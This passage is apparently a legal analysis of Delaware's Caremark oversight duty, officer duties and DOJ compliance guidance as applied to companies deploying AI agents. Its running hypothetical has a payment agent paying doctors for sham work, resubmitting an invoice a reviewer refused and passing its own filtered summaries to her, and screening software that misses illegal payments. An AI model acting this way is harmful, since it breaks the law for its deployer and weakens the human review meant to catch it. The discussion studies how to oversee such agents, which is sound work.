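Directors at the shoe company Skechers did even less and still won. Three executives often used the company's two corporate jets for personal trips. A board committee asked the chief financial officer for ways to reduce the flights and received none. A year and a half later, it asked management to draft a policy but never received one. The judge held that the problem was too small and contained for the missing policy to show bad faith. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the court expects more of directors as the danger grows, and some risks are so serious that inaction alone can support an inference of bad faith.

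An oversight claim usually fails if the defendant responded to the warnings, even weakly, but it can succeed if the defendant knowingly failed to respond. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Laster (2023) required facts suggesting that the defendant knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously did nothing about it. The inaction must also be sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith.

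Suppose the medical supplier's board reads that its AI agent has been paying doctors who delivered no work. The directors are probably safe from liability if they ask the legal department to investigate, even if it does a slow, poor job, but they risk liability if they read the report and do nothing. A report that employees approve payments in nine seconds each would be harder to classify. Zurn treated Boeing's unreliable stamping as an ongoing risk that management was handling, and a court might well see hasty approvals the same way, at least until someone connects them to unlawful payments.

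### What officers must do

The leading oversight cases concerned directors until the 2023 McDonald's case, which concerned an officer, David Fairhurst, who ran the company's human resources department from 2015 to 2019. Employees filed two coordinated rounds of complaints with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. A walkout in thirty cities followed the first round, and a one-day strike in ten cities followed the second. Shareholders alleged that Fairhurst's department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation for making them, and that he harassed employees himself.

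In January 2023 Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. He reasoned that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and that a board can learn only what the people running the business pass on to it. Officers must therefore try in good faith to set up systems that bring them the information the board needs. He also drew on agency law, which requires someone who acts for another to pass on facts the other would want to know. An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it upward.

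The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, and McDermott's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* notes that what it requires depends on the officer's responsibilities and authority. At the medical supplier, the chief financial officer would have to make a good-faith effort to learn what the agent pays and to whom, but the head of marketing would not. Serious cases are an exception. If the head of marketing received credible evidence that the company was paying for patient referrals, she could not ignore it, even though invoices are someone else's job.

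Laster's ruling still does not cover ordinary employees, such as the one who clicks "approve". She is her company's legal agent, so agency law or her employment contract may require her to tell her manager about a suspicious invoice, but Caremark does not.

Laster also required proof of bad faith to hold officers liable for failed oversight, even though no charter can protect them from liability for carelessness in a suit on the company's behalf. The bad-faith requirement is therefore part of the oversight duty itself and applies whatever the charter says.

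Fairhurst's case ended five weeks later. On March 1 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, criticism of their efforts to address the red flags did not show bad faith. The shareholders had never asked the board to sue Fairhurst, arguing that asking was pointless because the directors faced liability in the same affair. That argument failed once the claims against the directors were dismissed, so Laster (2023), in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, although he had found it legally adequate in January. Directors who respond to a problem well enough to avoid liability usually also decide whether the company sues the officer who ignored it.

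A company can sue its own former officer without this difficulty. Segway, the maker of personal transporters, sued its former president over discrepancies in sales figures and unpaid customer accounts. The judge dismissed the claim in December 2023, holding that officers are liable only for bad faith and that problems with sales and customers are not the kind of red flags the duty concerns.

### Costly mistakes that break no law

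Delaware judges treat a violation of law differently from a business risk that turned out badly. The leading authority is the 2009 Citigroup decision, in which shareholders blamed directors for the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. William Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that a duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different" from a duty to monitor for illegal conduct. Companies earn money by taking risks. A judge who already knows the result can hardly tell whether the directors weighed a risk properly, but directors have no discretion to let the company break the law.

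The SolarWinds decision of 2022 applied this distinction to computer security. Hackers broke into the software company and used its product to reach its customers. The judge held that how much to spend on preventing other people's crimes is a business decision, unless a law or regulation requires particular precautions. No Delaware court had yet imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, though the judge could imagine an extreme case where one might. Weinstein and colleagues note that he considered cybersecurity mission-critical for online companies. The claim still failed, so showing that a danger is central to the business is not enough.

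In Will (2026), *Marchner v. Riley*, a shareholder complained about a board with worse habits. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, put $216.5 million into a buyout of Franchise Group, the owner of several store chains, in 2023. Its directors discussed the deal for just over an hour, using financial projections from January although much worse ones had been available for three days. They approved it in writing the next day. Months after the deal closed, a federal fraud case implicated Brian Kahn, who led Franchise Group and was a friend of B. Riley's founder. Kahn denied involvement at the time. Franchise Group later went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

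Will dismissed the suit in March 2026. A Caremark claim requires actual knowledge, but the shareholder argued that directors "should have" known the projections were out of date. In any case, old projections and risky loans are business matters. When evidence of a possible crime appeared, the board had a law firm investigate. The company's auditor objected that the firm already worked for B. Riley, so the board hired a second firm. The alleged fraud took place at a separate investment firm, whose internal compliance B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor.

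Many businesses use AI agents that other companies built. By Will's reasoning, a deployer's directors would have no Caremark duty to monitor compliance inside the developer's company. They would still have to monitor mission-critical legal risks in what the agent does for their own business.

Suppose the medical supplier's agent misplaces a decimal point and submits a $400,000 payment to a doctor for $40,000 of real work, and the employee approves it without looking. Human review has failed and the company has lost $360,000, but it has broken no law. The directors would normally face no Caremark claim, even if they knew that approvals were hasty. If the employee just as carelessly approves $40,000 for sham consulting, the payment is illegal and the duty of oversight may apply. Caremark is therefore of limited use for improving human review in general, because it leaves out most ordinary mistakes.

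Some laws regulate the checking itself, and the duty of oversight reaches further where they apply. AmSouth got into legal trouble for failing to report suspicious transactions, whether or not it lost money on them. A bank that used an AI agent to screen transactions could break the same law if the agent missed suspicious ones and nobody filed a report.

Directors who choose to break the law because it is profitable are at the other extreme. Shapira calls this the business-plan type of claim and traces it to a 2011 decision about the mining company Massey Energy. According to Zurn's summary, shareholders in that case alleged that a dominant chief executive knowingly flouted mine safety laws to save money. Directors who kept an AI agent running because its illegal payments brought in patients would be open to a similar claim, however good their monitoring system was.

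The line between business and legal risk is less clear than these examples suggest. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that described business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white". But she classed Boeing's inexperienced workforce as a business risk, even though inexperienced workers can make mistakes that break safety rules. Similarly, a company makes business decisions about how many human reviewers to employ, how long to give them and what to show them, but these decisions also affect how many unlawful payments get through.

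### Why carelessness is not enough

Delaware's threshold for bad faith is higher than the term may suggest. In its corporate law, even gross negligence means something close to recklessness, which is disregarding a known risk that is serious and unjustified. For bad faith, the director must also know that he is failing in his duty. A director may be reckless if he realizes that rushed employees might approve an illegal payment but accepts that risk because he thinks the overall system is adequate. He acts in bad faith if he learns that illegal payments are going out, knows that he ought to act and does nothing.

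Allen's argument about keeping qualified people willing to serve, which Holland repeated, is plausible, but it would also support a gross negligence test, which is also hard to fail. The better defense is that a bad-faith test should reduce the influence of hindsight. Judges see these cases after something has gone wrong, when a line on page forty of an old report can look like an obvious warning. Under a negligence test, they would have to decide whether a reasonable director would have acted on that line, which is hard to do without thinking of the accident. Under a bad-faith test, they have to decide what the directors actually knew and believed.

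The threshold does not reduce the company's own penalties, and a suit against the directors costs the company even more. The judge in the Walgreens case complained that the shareholders had added years of expensive litigation to the loss they were suing over.

The main objection to the test is that it can reward ignorance. Shapira argues that directors have strong incentives not to learn about decisions that put profit ahead of everything else. If they ask fewer questions, a shareholder can prove less about what they knew. The first route to liability partly addresses this, but it does little about a director who receives the reports and never asks a follow-up question.

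The hindsight argument seems convincing for outside directors, who meet a few times a year and rely on summaries. It is weaker for officers, who work full time, control the details and can more easily find out what a vague warning means. Laster adjusted the scope of the duty to the officer's job but kept the same bad faith threshold for both groups.

### How often claims survive

Lawyers usually describe the odds of dismissal without giving numbers. Weinstein and colleagues, for example, write that the Court of Chancery "almost always" dismissed these claims in the past, but give no figure. Calculating a reliable rate would require a list of every claim filed, including those that attracted no attention. It would also require deciding how to count a case like McDonald's, in which the claim against Fairhurst survived a motion to dismiss in January but was dismissed in March.

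Weinstein and colleagues observe that the claims that have survived in recent years generally involved egregious facts and an extreme event, usually one that killed people or damaged their health. That describes Blue Bell and the first Boeing case, but not Kandi. In another case involving serious harm to people, Delaware's Supreme Court revived claims over the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen's role in the opioid crisis, even though a federal court had found after a trial that the company complied with the law.

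Courts have since ruled both ways. According to Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, a judge in September 2025 allowed most claims to proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who had allegedly failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with FDA rules. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes a January 2026 decision that let shareholders sue a company's directors and chief executive over sexual misconduct. The B. Riley and Boeing dismissals followed in March and August. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the Boeing ruling as narrowing liability, while Wachtell Lipton saw it as reaffirming a principle that Delaware courts already applied.

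## The view that the existing duty already covers AI agents

Delaware's duty of oversight has never depended on what causes a legal risk. The leading cases concerned payments to doctors, contaminated ice cream and unsafe aircraft, and judges asked much the same of each board. Some lawyers think this duty already covers AI agents, so no new one is needed. In their view, if an agent can break the law in a way that threatens the business, directors must already try in good faith to monitor it.

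Pierluigi Matera, a law professor in Rome and Boston, makes this case in a 2026 paper, *From Red Flags to Black Boxes*. His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI does not change the standard of liability. Directors are still liable only for bad faith and do not guarantee that the technology works. But AI does change how they prove good faith. Once software determines which problems reach the board, a judge has more reason to examine how the directors checked the software and how they responded when it went wrong.

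One advantage of an old, broadly worded duty is that it already exists. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about directors' duty to act in the company's best interests. That duty applies to every corporate decision, so it is flexible enough to cover AI, although courts rarely enforce it.

### Software in the board's reporting system

Matera writes mostly about software that monitors a company's activity rather than software that acts for the company. Companies use AI to screen transactions, look for anomalies and filter employees' complaints. The medical supplier might use one AI system to pay invoices and another to look for suspicious payments and draft the board's quarterly report. A mistake by the payment agent could cost the company $40,000, but a mistake by the reporting software could hide every similar payment from the directors.

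Matera thinks the first route to liability, having no reporting system, is unchanged for software of this kind. Directors need not understand how a model works internally, and some errors are inevitable, but directors must make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the system. In a second post, *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera says this typically requires a manager responsible for the software, regular reports to the board, periodic reviews of the software's performance and limits, and a way to raise problems.

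Courts already look for most of these things, and the reasoning in Blue Bell applies easily to AI agents. Blue Bell's executives gave the board good news about food safety and left out the bad. A program that shows directors only the ten payments it scores as most suspicious could have the same effect if nobody on the board knows who chose that cutoff or what falls below it. A judge could recognize this problem without understanding how the model works.

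The content of a periodic review is harder to specify. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, note that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes it difficult to learn why a model behaves as it does. A reviewer who cannot follow the model's reasons can still measure its results, for example by testing it on payments already known to be illegal. But Delaware judges would probably credit the directors for ordering the test and give less weight to the score.

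Montagnani and Passador (2026) raise a deeper doubt in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the European law calls into question the reasons courts have for deferring to boards at all. Delaware leaves the design of monitoring to directors' business judgment. That deference is easier to justify if directors exercised some judgment than if they accepted the default settings of a vendor's software and read a summary the software wrote. Matera can answer that directors who never asked what the software did have not made a good-faith effort. That answer covers directors who were completely passive, but not those who asked a few questions and understood little of the reply.

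### When the monitoring tool itself is failing

The second route to liability requires directors to ignore a warning knowingly, and they cannot ignore one that never appeared. So if the screening software misses a sham consulting contract, the miss alone proves nothing against them. Matera's most original suggestion is that courts should also look for signs that the monitoring tool has stopped working. He calls these "second-order red flags", and they include:

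- alert rates that fall, or stay strangely flat, without explanation;
- drift, in which a model loses accuracy because the cases it now meets differ from the ones it learned from;
- conflict between the software's results and outside evidence, such as regulators' inquiries or whistleblowers' complaints.

Suppose the medical supplier's software flags 40 of 2,000 payments to doctors in one quarter and 6 of 3,000 a year later, a drop from 2% to 0.2%. The company may have cleaned up its contracts, or dishonest doctors may have learned to word their invoices so that the software misses them. Then two employees call the ethics hotline about two doctors who are paid for doing nothing. The software flagged neither doctor, which makes it much harder to believe that the company cleaned up its contracts. On Matera's account, directors who see both the drop and the missed doctors and carry on as before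 may be consciously disregarding a red flag.

The shareholders in *Stone v. Ritter* lost after conceding that no red flags had reached the directors. The case therefore does not support Matera's post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, which describes it as one where liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. A board whose screening software stops working unnoticed is in much the same position as the directors in *Stone*.

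The Kandi case would have supported his argument better, because the audit committee there kept trusting managers whose reports had already proved unreliable. The same reasoning could apply to a board that keeps trusting software it knows to be unreliable.

A more serious obstacle came in August 2026, five months after Matera's first post, when Zurn treated Boeing's unreliable stamping as a risk that management was handling. By the same reasoning, directors who learn that their screening software misses illegal payments are probably safe once they hear that engineers are working on it. The rule that a warning must resemble the later harm is another obstacle, because a falling alert rate suggests that the software is missing something but doesn't show what. Shareholders would have a much better case if a hotline complaint had named the sham contracts.

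### AI as a mission-critical risk

AI can also become so important to a company's legal compliance that the board must monitor it as a mission-critical risk. Matera's examples include banks that use it to detect money laundering and healthcare companies that use it to follow regulations. He calls this a third basis, but Holland's two routes to liability are still the only ones.

Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, sensibly argues that a system qualifies only if it materially affects a risk at the core of the company's business or compliance. The possibility of a harmful output is not enough. The medical supplier's payment agent would probably qualify, because paying for referrals is a crime, but an agent that drafts its marketing emails probably would not.

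Meson goes too far, though, in calling the decision to deploy AI a "Caremark event" that exposes directors to personal liability before anyone switches the system on. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* says more cautiously that courts will generally protect strategic decisions about AI, but that ignoring its legal risks could become an oversight problem. A board that buys a poor agent after a short discussion has made a bad business decision, but it is at greater legal risk if it never arranges to find out whether the agent's payments are legal.

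### Whether software can be an expert

Delaware does not expect directors to check everything themselves. Section 141(e) of the *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and board committees tell them. As quoted in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), the section also covers information from "any other person" on matters the directors reasonably believe are within that person's "professional or expert competence". That person must have been selected with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists accounting firms, lawyers and investment banks as typical experts.

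Software does not fit this wording easily, because the law does not treat it as a person. California's statute also lists the people on whom directors may rely, and an article on JD Supra raises the same doubt about AI reports under that statute. But AI output can reach a Delaware board in other ways. If the chief financial officer presents a report that an AI system drafted, the directors are relying on the officer. The agent's payment log might count as one of the company's records.

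A software vendor is a better candidate, since companies can be persons in law and accounting firms already serve as experts. The vendor's expertise, though, is in its software. It may know how often its model catches fraudulent invoices in tests, but it does not know whether a particular doctor earned $40,000. Directors should also be wary of a vendor's sales claims. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee, which gives directors little assurance.

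*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes an Australian dispute that shows what can go wrong without a human expert. Two director-shareholders asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two had treated the third shareholder oppressively, and remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

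Section 141(e) may matter less in a Caremark case than the discussion above suggests, because it protects only good-faith reliance, and a Caremark claim already fails unless the director acted in bad faith. The more useful part of Matera's advice is that reliance must be informed and that directors should reconsider it from time to time. A director who keeps trusting software after learning that it fails will have trouble showing either. Section 141(e) also names only directors and members of board committees, so it does not protect the officers who work most closely with the software.

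### Star Entertainment and computer-made summaries

Directors may also use AI themselves to get through the papers management sends them. An Australian judge considered this in March 2026 in *ASIC v Bekier*. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, had sued former leaders of the casino company Star Entertainment over its handling of money-laundering and crime risks.

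Justice Michael Lee found that Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and its chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. Lee dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC. Martin has appealed, as Neilson (2026) reported in *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*.

The directors argued that nobody could expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee rejected this because a board can and must control the information it receives. The directors won instead because, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, they could rely on the chief executive and general counsel to raise serious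 risks, and neither had done so. Some of the relevant information was in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports, and nothing had given the directors reason to stop trusting management.

Lee also commented on AI, although the outcome did not depend on whether any director had used it. According to Shadow AI Watch, he saw nothing inherently wrong with AI assistance but warned against "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries. He wanted boards to adopt a policy and to be open about how managers and directors condense information. Technology might help a director understand the papers, he wrote, but it "cannot displace judgment". The same site cites a survey of US public company directors in which half used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 22% of boards had formal AI policies.

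Lee's comments fit Matera's view, since he applied an existing duty to a new tool, but that duty differs from Delaware's. Australian law requires care and diligence, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI in the boardroom* notes that courts assess both objectively, so a regulator can win without proving bad faith. Suppose a director of the medical supplier reads a two-page AI summary that leaves out an appendix on payments to doctors. ASIC could argue that a careful director would have read more. Under Delaware law, reading only the summary would be carelessness at worst, unless the director knew it was unreliable or used it to avoid finding out.

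Matera expects AI to leave richer records, which could help either side in court. A summary that one director made on a personal account may be an exception, because Delaware's amended inspection law covers materials given to the board, which probably don't include it.

Lee (2026) returned to the subject that August in a lecture, *All the Right Notes*, pointing out that people were producing bloated board papers before AI began summarizing them. He saw little sense in making people do expensive legal work that needs no judgment, but opposed delegating decisions whose legitimacy depends on human judgment.

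AI agents raise a harder problem than summaries do, because an agent acts on its conclusions. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave a lecture on AI and directors' duties in May 2026. Discussing the lecture, Better Boards asks whether relying on AI could in substance be an unlawful delegation of a director's powers, and says that agents working with limited supervision make the problem more acute.

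### Lawyers' advice and the missing rulings

Law firms have turned these ideas into advice for boards. Morrison & Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* recommends an inventory of the company's AI uses, ranked by risk, with a named owner for AI governance and regular reports to the board. It also recommends that directors use audits or tests to confirm that controls exist "in practice, not just on paper", and that the minutes show they asked questions. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) suggests that boards ask whether sensitive and strategic decisions involving AI have enough human oversight.

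Akin Gump also sees a reason for directors to be nervous, which is that AI has no baseline comparable to the rules that require public companies to have independent audit committees with written charters. Directors who follow those rules can be fairly sure that they have not utterly failed to set up a system, although the rules may offer less reassurance than that suggests, since Kandi's audit committee had a charter too. The lack of any minimum for AI still matters if most companies have adopted AI without matching governance structures, as lawyers at Alston & Bird wrote in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*.

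This advice is more demanding than anything a Delaware court has required for AI. In May 2026 Bongiorno and colleagues wrote that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI risk. A month later, lawyers at Akerman knew of no final Delaware decision applying Caremark specifically to failures of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The Walgreens case over insulin pens involved automated dispensing, but the court based its decision on how the directors responded to a known billing problem.

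A suit reported in November 2026 is closer in subject but may do little to settle whether the duty covers AI agents. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit alleging that the directors of Google's parent company ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The shareholder filed in a California federal court rather than in Delaware, and the claims concern how a developer trained its models, not how a deployer supervised an agent. Matera's account of the law is therefore a prediction, though it rests on thirty years of cases.

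### What the duty can require of human review

Matera's approach can show whether the board supervised its systems and whether officers passed on warnings. It offers no test of whether the accounts employee examined the $40,000 payment, because the duty of oversight does not apply to her.

A board can decide which controls the company depends on, even though it cannot watch every click. If the medical supplier's directors rely on a person to approve every payment to a doctor, that person's approval is part of the control system, just as the screening software is. The idea of a failing monitor then applies to people too, although Matera does not extend it that far. If the approver refused 30 of 1,000 payments last year and none of 4,000 this year, directors have the same reason to worry as they would about a falling alert rate. Meson comes close to this position when he writes that a chief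 compliance officer cannot certify that a monitoring program exists without verifying that it works.

Suppose the internal auditors put 20 false invoices in her queue and she approves 19. If the chief financial officer hides the result, he may be breaching his own duty of oversight. If the directors see it and knowingly do nothing while illegal payments continue, they risk liability too. So the existing duty can require officers and directors to address human review that they know is failing.

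But if officers order new training and it does not help, Zurn's treatment of Boeing's stamping suggests that they would not be liable. If nobody runs the test, officers have no result to ignore. Meson's rule would require them to find out whether the approvals work, but Delaware's bad-faith standard does not clearly go that far, because an officer who sincerely assumes that they work and never checks has probably been no worse than careless.

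## The view that the same tests should apply to each human reviewer

The duty of oversight covers only directors and officers, but a court, regulator or employer could still apply the questions Delaware judges ask about boards to the person who approves an AI agent's actions. They could ask whether the accounts employee was responsible for checking payments to doctors, whether she had the papers and time to do it, and whether she had the power to stop a payment. No court appears to have tested a reviewer this way, and the published arguments are similar but not the same.

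*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a work of philosophy, comes closest to this view. Its aim is to find the conditions under which someone genuinely carries out an oversight role, rather than holding one that is "merely formally assigned". Laster drew much the same contrast when he wrote of Kandi's "trappings of oversight". But Baum and colleagues do not base their argument on Delaware law, and they do not want a person to approve every action. They argue that an agent that waits for permission at each step loses the independence that made it worth using, while a person who watches only overall patterns notices some harms too late. In their example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour, and reviewing every reply would take up the time the agent was meant to save her. They would therefore move much of her work to before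 and after the agent acts. She would set its rules, including when it must stop and ask her, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite *Caremark* and the Blue Bell decision in a footnote about AI agents that employees use without approval. They conclude that directors and officers ought to know about the resulting harm, whether or not they do. That conclusion fits the Australian statutes in the same footnote better than it fits Delaware law, where a *Caremark* claim requires actual knowledge. It also concerns directors and officers, not the human reviewer.

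*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, discusses a draft Delaware law that would create the AIC, a company managed by an AI agent with a single human or corporate owner. It suggests that if lawyers sign off on important transactions, a court could treat the owner as having exercised oversight. If other people's sign-offs can count as the owner's oversight, it matters a great deal whether those people read what they signed.

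Applying the boardroom tests to an individual reviewer is therefore an extrapolation from the cases, and it needs one adjustment. It should borrow the evidence that judges look for, but not the standard of liability. An accounts employee who works through her queue every day is almost never acting in bad faith, so she would pass Delaware's threshold whether or not anyone had checked the payments.

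### Six questions about a reviewer

The table turns the markers from the Delaware cases into questions about the medical supplier's accounts employee. The questions and the bad answers are inferences from those cases, and no court has adopted them as rules.

| Question | Closest point in the cases | A bad answer at the medical supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the job, and for which risk? | Boeing's audit committee oversaw "risk", but its charter did not mention aircraft safety | Her job is to "process invoices", and nobody has told her that paying for referrals is a crime |
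| What does she see that the agent did not select? | Executives chose what Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors heard | The agent writes a summary and attaches the documents it considers relevant |
| How long does she have? | Kandi's audit committee met for thirty minutes in a year | A few seconds for each payment |
| Can she refuse without penalty? | None | Her bonus depends on how many payments she clears |
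| What happens after she refuses? | Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident | The agent submits the same invoice again, and a colleague approves it |
| Do failures reach someone senior? | Boeing's Safety Review Board had no link to the directors | Her manager keeps the error count and shows it to nobody |

The second question is harder to satisfy with an AI agent than with human managers. An agent that has misread a consulting contract will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so the summary will match the payment it proposes. The employee needs at least one piece of evidence that did not pass through the agent, such as the signed contract or the report the doctor was supposed to deliver.

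The fourth question has no counterpart because directors don't need management's permission to say no. No judge had to ask whether Kandi's audit committee feared that management would punish it for refusing. For an employee, being free to refuse may matter more than anything else on the list. She can approve with one click, but refusing may mean filling in a form, taking an angry call from the doctor's office and explaining to her manager why the queue is growing.

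One marker from the cases, a schedule, does not fit a human reviewer neatly. Boards need one because they meet only a few times a year, but a reviewer looks at payments every day. The nearest equivalent is a schedule for testing her work.

The theory of Meaningful Human Control, which Baum and colleagues take from earlier philosophers, helps explain why testing is so useful. In this theory, a system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Baum and colleagues apply this to the AI agent, but it applies to the reviewer too. Her approval is a check on an invoice only if she would have refused it had it been false. The approval log cannot show this, because it records only what she did with the invoices she received. Even a year without refusals proves little, since all the invoices may have been genuine. Auditors can test whether she would refuse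 a false invoice by planting some that they know are false.

### Eighteen seconds or nine minutes

If the medical supplier's agent proposes 1,200 payments a day and one employee has six hours to review them, she has 18 seconds for each payment. In that time she can read the payee's name and the amount, and perhaps notice a number that looks too large, but she can't open a contract.

The internal auditors plant 60 errors among the payments over several weeks. The errors are duplicate bills, wrong amounts and payments under sham consulting contracts. She catches 9 of them (15%) and approves the other 51. Sixty is a small sample, so her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%, but even at 26% she would miss roughly three errors in four.

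The company then changes her job so that she reviews only forty high-risk payments a day. She has nine minutes for each, which fills the same six hours and gives her time to read the contract, look for the doctor's report and call the department that supposedly asked for the work. The payment system sends the other 1,160 payments without a person's approval, within built-in limits, and the auditors check a sample each month.

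It is tempting to assume that this must be better, but it depends on how the company chooses the forty. If it chose them at random, they would contain on average one-thirtieth of the errors. That is 2 out of 60, so even a perfect reviewer would catch far fewer than the 9 she caught before. To do better than the old design, the share of errors that reaches her, multiplied by the share of those that she catches, has to exceed 15%:

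- If half of the errors reach her, she must catch more than 30% of them.
- If a quarter reach her, she must catch more than 60%.
- If only 15% reach her, she cannot do better than before, even if she catches them all.

This arithmetic gives every error the same weight, which the company should not do. A duplicate bill for gloves might cost it $90, while paying a doctor for referrals is a crime. The company could reasonably let more small mistakes through to catch more of the serious ones.

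The selection rule should also use facts that the agent cannot change. The company might send her every payment to a doctor, every first payment to a new supplier and every payment above a fixed amount. If those came to more than forty a day, it would need a second reviewer or a slower agent. If the agent decided which payments were risky, the same misreading that made it propose a bad payment could also stop it from sending her that payment. Sending her a few ordinary payments at random would help show what the rule is missing. Baum and colleagues would call a rule like this an escalation condition, which someone with authority over the agent sets in advance to determine when a person must step in.

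Under either design, the directors would probably avoid Caremark liability by Holland's first route, which applies only if they utterly failed to set up any system. In the original design, a named employee looks at every payment, and the company keeps a log and tests her. On paper, this looks more thorough than the redesign because a person approves 1,200 payments instead of 40.

A shareholder's best reply would be to cite the Kandi case, since 18 seconds is as inadequate for a consulting contract as thirty minutes was for a year of audit work. But Kandi's directors were responsible for how rarely they met, whereas the employee did not set her own workload. The argument is stronger against whoever assigned her 1,200 payments a day. Even then, it supports a Caremark claim only if that person was a director or officer and knew that the checks could not work.

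The second route requires that directors consciously failed to monitor the system they had. Before the test, perhaps nobody above the employee knew how much she missed. Afterwards, the company has a warning about illegal payments if some of the 51 errors she missed were sham contracts and not just wrong amounts. Ignoring that warning would be risky, but under the reasoning in the Walgreens case and the second Boeing ruling, an officer who orders a training course is probably safe even if she catches only 10 of 60 errors in the next test.

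So the original design can let through 51 errors out of 60 and still pass a test of effort at every level, because the employee worked hard, her manager arranged training and the directors read the report. The redesign would also pass, with a better record of response, but the company has little reason under the Caremark tests to prefer it.

### The Justice Department's three questions

Federal prosecutors go further than Delaware judges. When they investigate a company, they look at its compliance program, meaning the rules, staff and checks it uses to obey the law. What they find can affect whether they charge the company, how large a penalty they seek and what changes they demand. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask three questions:

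- Is the program well designed?
- Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
- Does it work in practice?

The September 2024 version is still in use, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. A July commentary, WLF (2026), adds that prosecutors increasingly expect companies to learn from misconduct elsewhere in their industry as well as from their own. For example, a medical supplier could not easily claim, thirty years after *Caremark*, that sham consulting contracts came as a surprise.

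The second question is close to what Delaware courts ask, and the guidance tells prosecutors to find out whether a company has only a "paper program". Strine and Zurn declined to ask the third question. It matters a great deal in the payments example, because the original design does reasonably well on the second question but terribly on the third.

Many of the more detailed questions apply directly to the accounts employee. The guidance calls people with approval authority "gatekeepers", and prosecutors ask whether they know what misconduct to look for and when to raise a concern. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether the company has refused its compliance staff's requests for more resources. For consultants and other outsiders, prosecutors should check that the contract describes the services, that the consultant is performing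 them and that the pay is in proportion to the work. The employee could check all of that in nine minutes, but not in 18 seconds.

Another question in the guidance is whether a company spends far more on technology for winning business than on technology for detecting risks. A company whose agent can propose 1,200 payments a day, all checked manually by one person, seems to have that kind of imbalance. The guidance also covers what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. The reviewer's results on the planted errors provide one. If a screening program finds 40 of the same 60 errors, the human approval is the weaker control.

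The redesign does well by these standards, since prosecutors may give credit to a program that concentrates on high-risk transactions even if it fails to prevent an offense. A training course alone does less well, because prosecutors deciding whether a company needs an outside monitor consider whether it has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. The medical supplier would have to plant more errors after the training and count again, which Zurn's reasoning about Boeing's unreliable stamping did not require.

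On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". The term is the department's usual name for AI and doesn't imply unusually powerful systems. *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026) reported that the department had told employees in October to use the term in most circumstances. In the announcement, a co-chair of the department's task force urged companies to limit their agents' authority, monitor the effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

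*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the new memo warns that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls are effective. Telling an employee to review each payment carefully seems no better. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI may do and how management learns of incidents and responds. The memo treats early detection as strong evidence that a program was working if it lets the company fix the problem in time and report itself. That favors the auditors who looked for missed errors over a manager who was content with a full approval log.

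Prosecutors' guidance has limits as a model for judging reviewers. The 2024 document is neither a checklist nor a formula, and the new memo creates no legal obligations. As Smalley reports, unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will still look for willful participation or willful blindness. Prosecutors ask their questions only during an investigation, and mostly about the company. The answers can show that the company's review was poor without settling what the reviewer herself should answer for.

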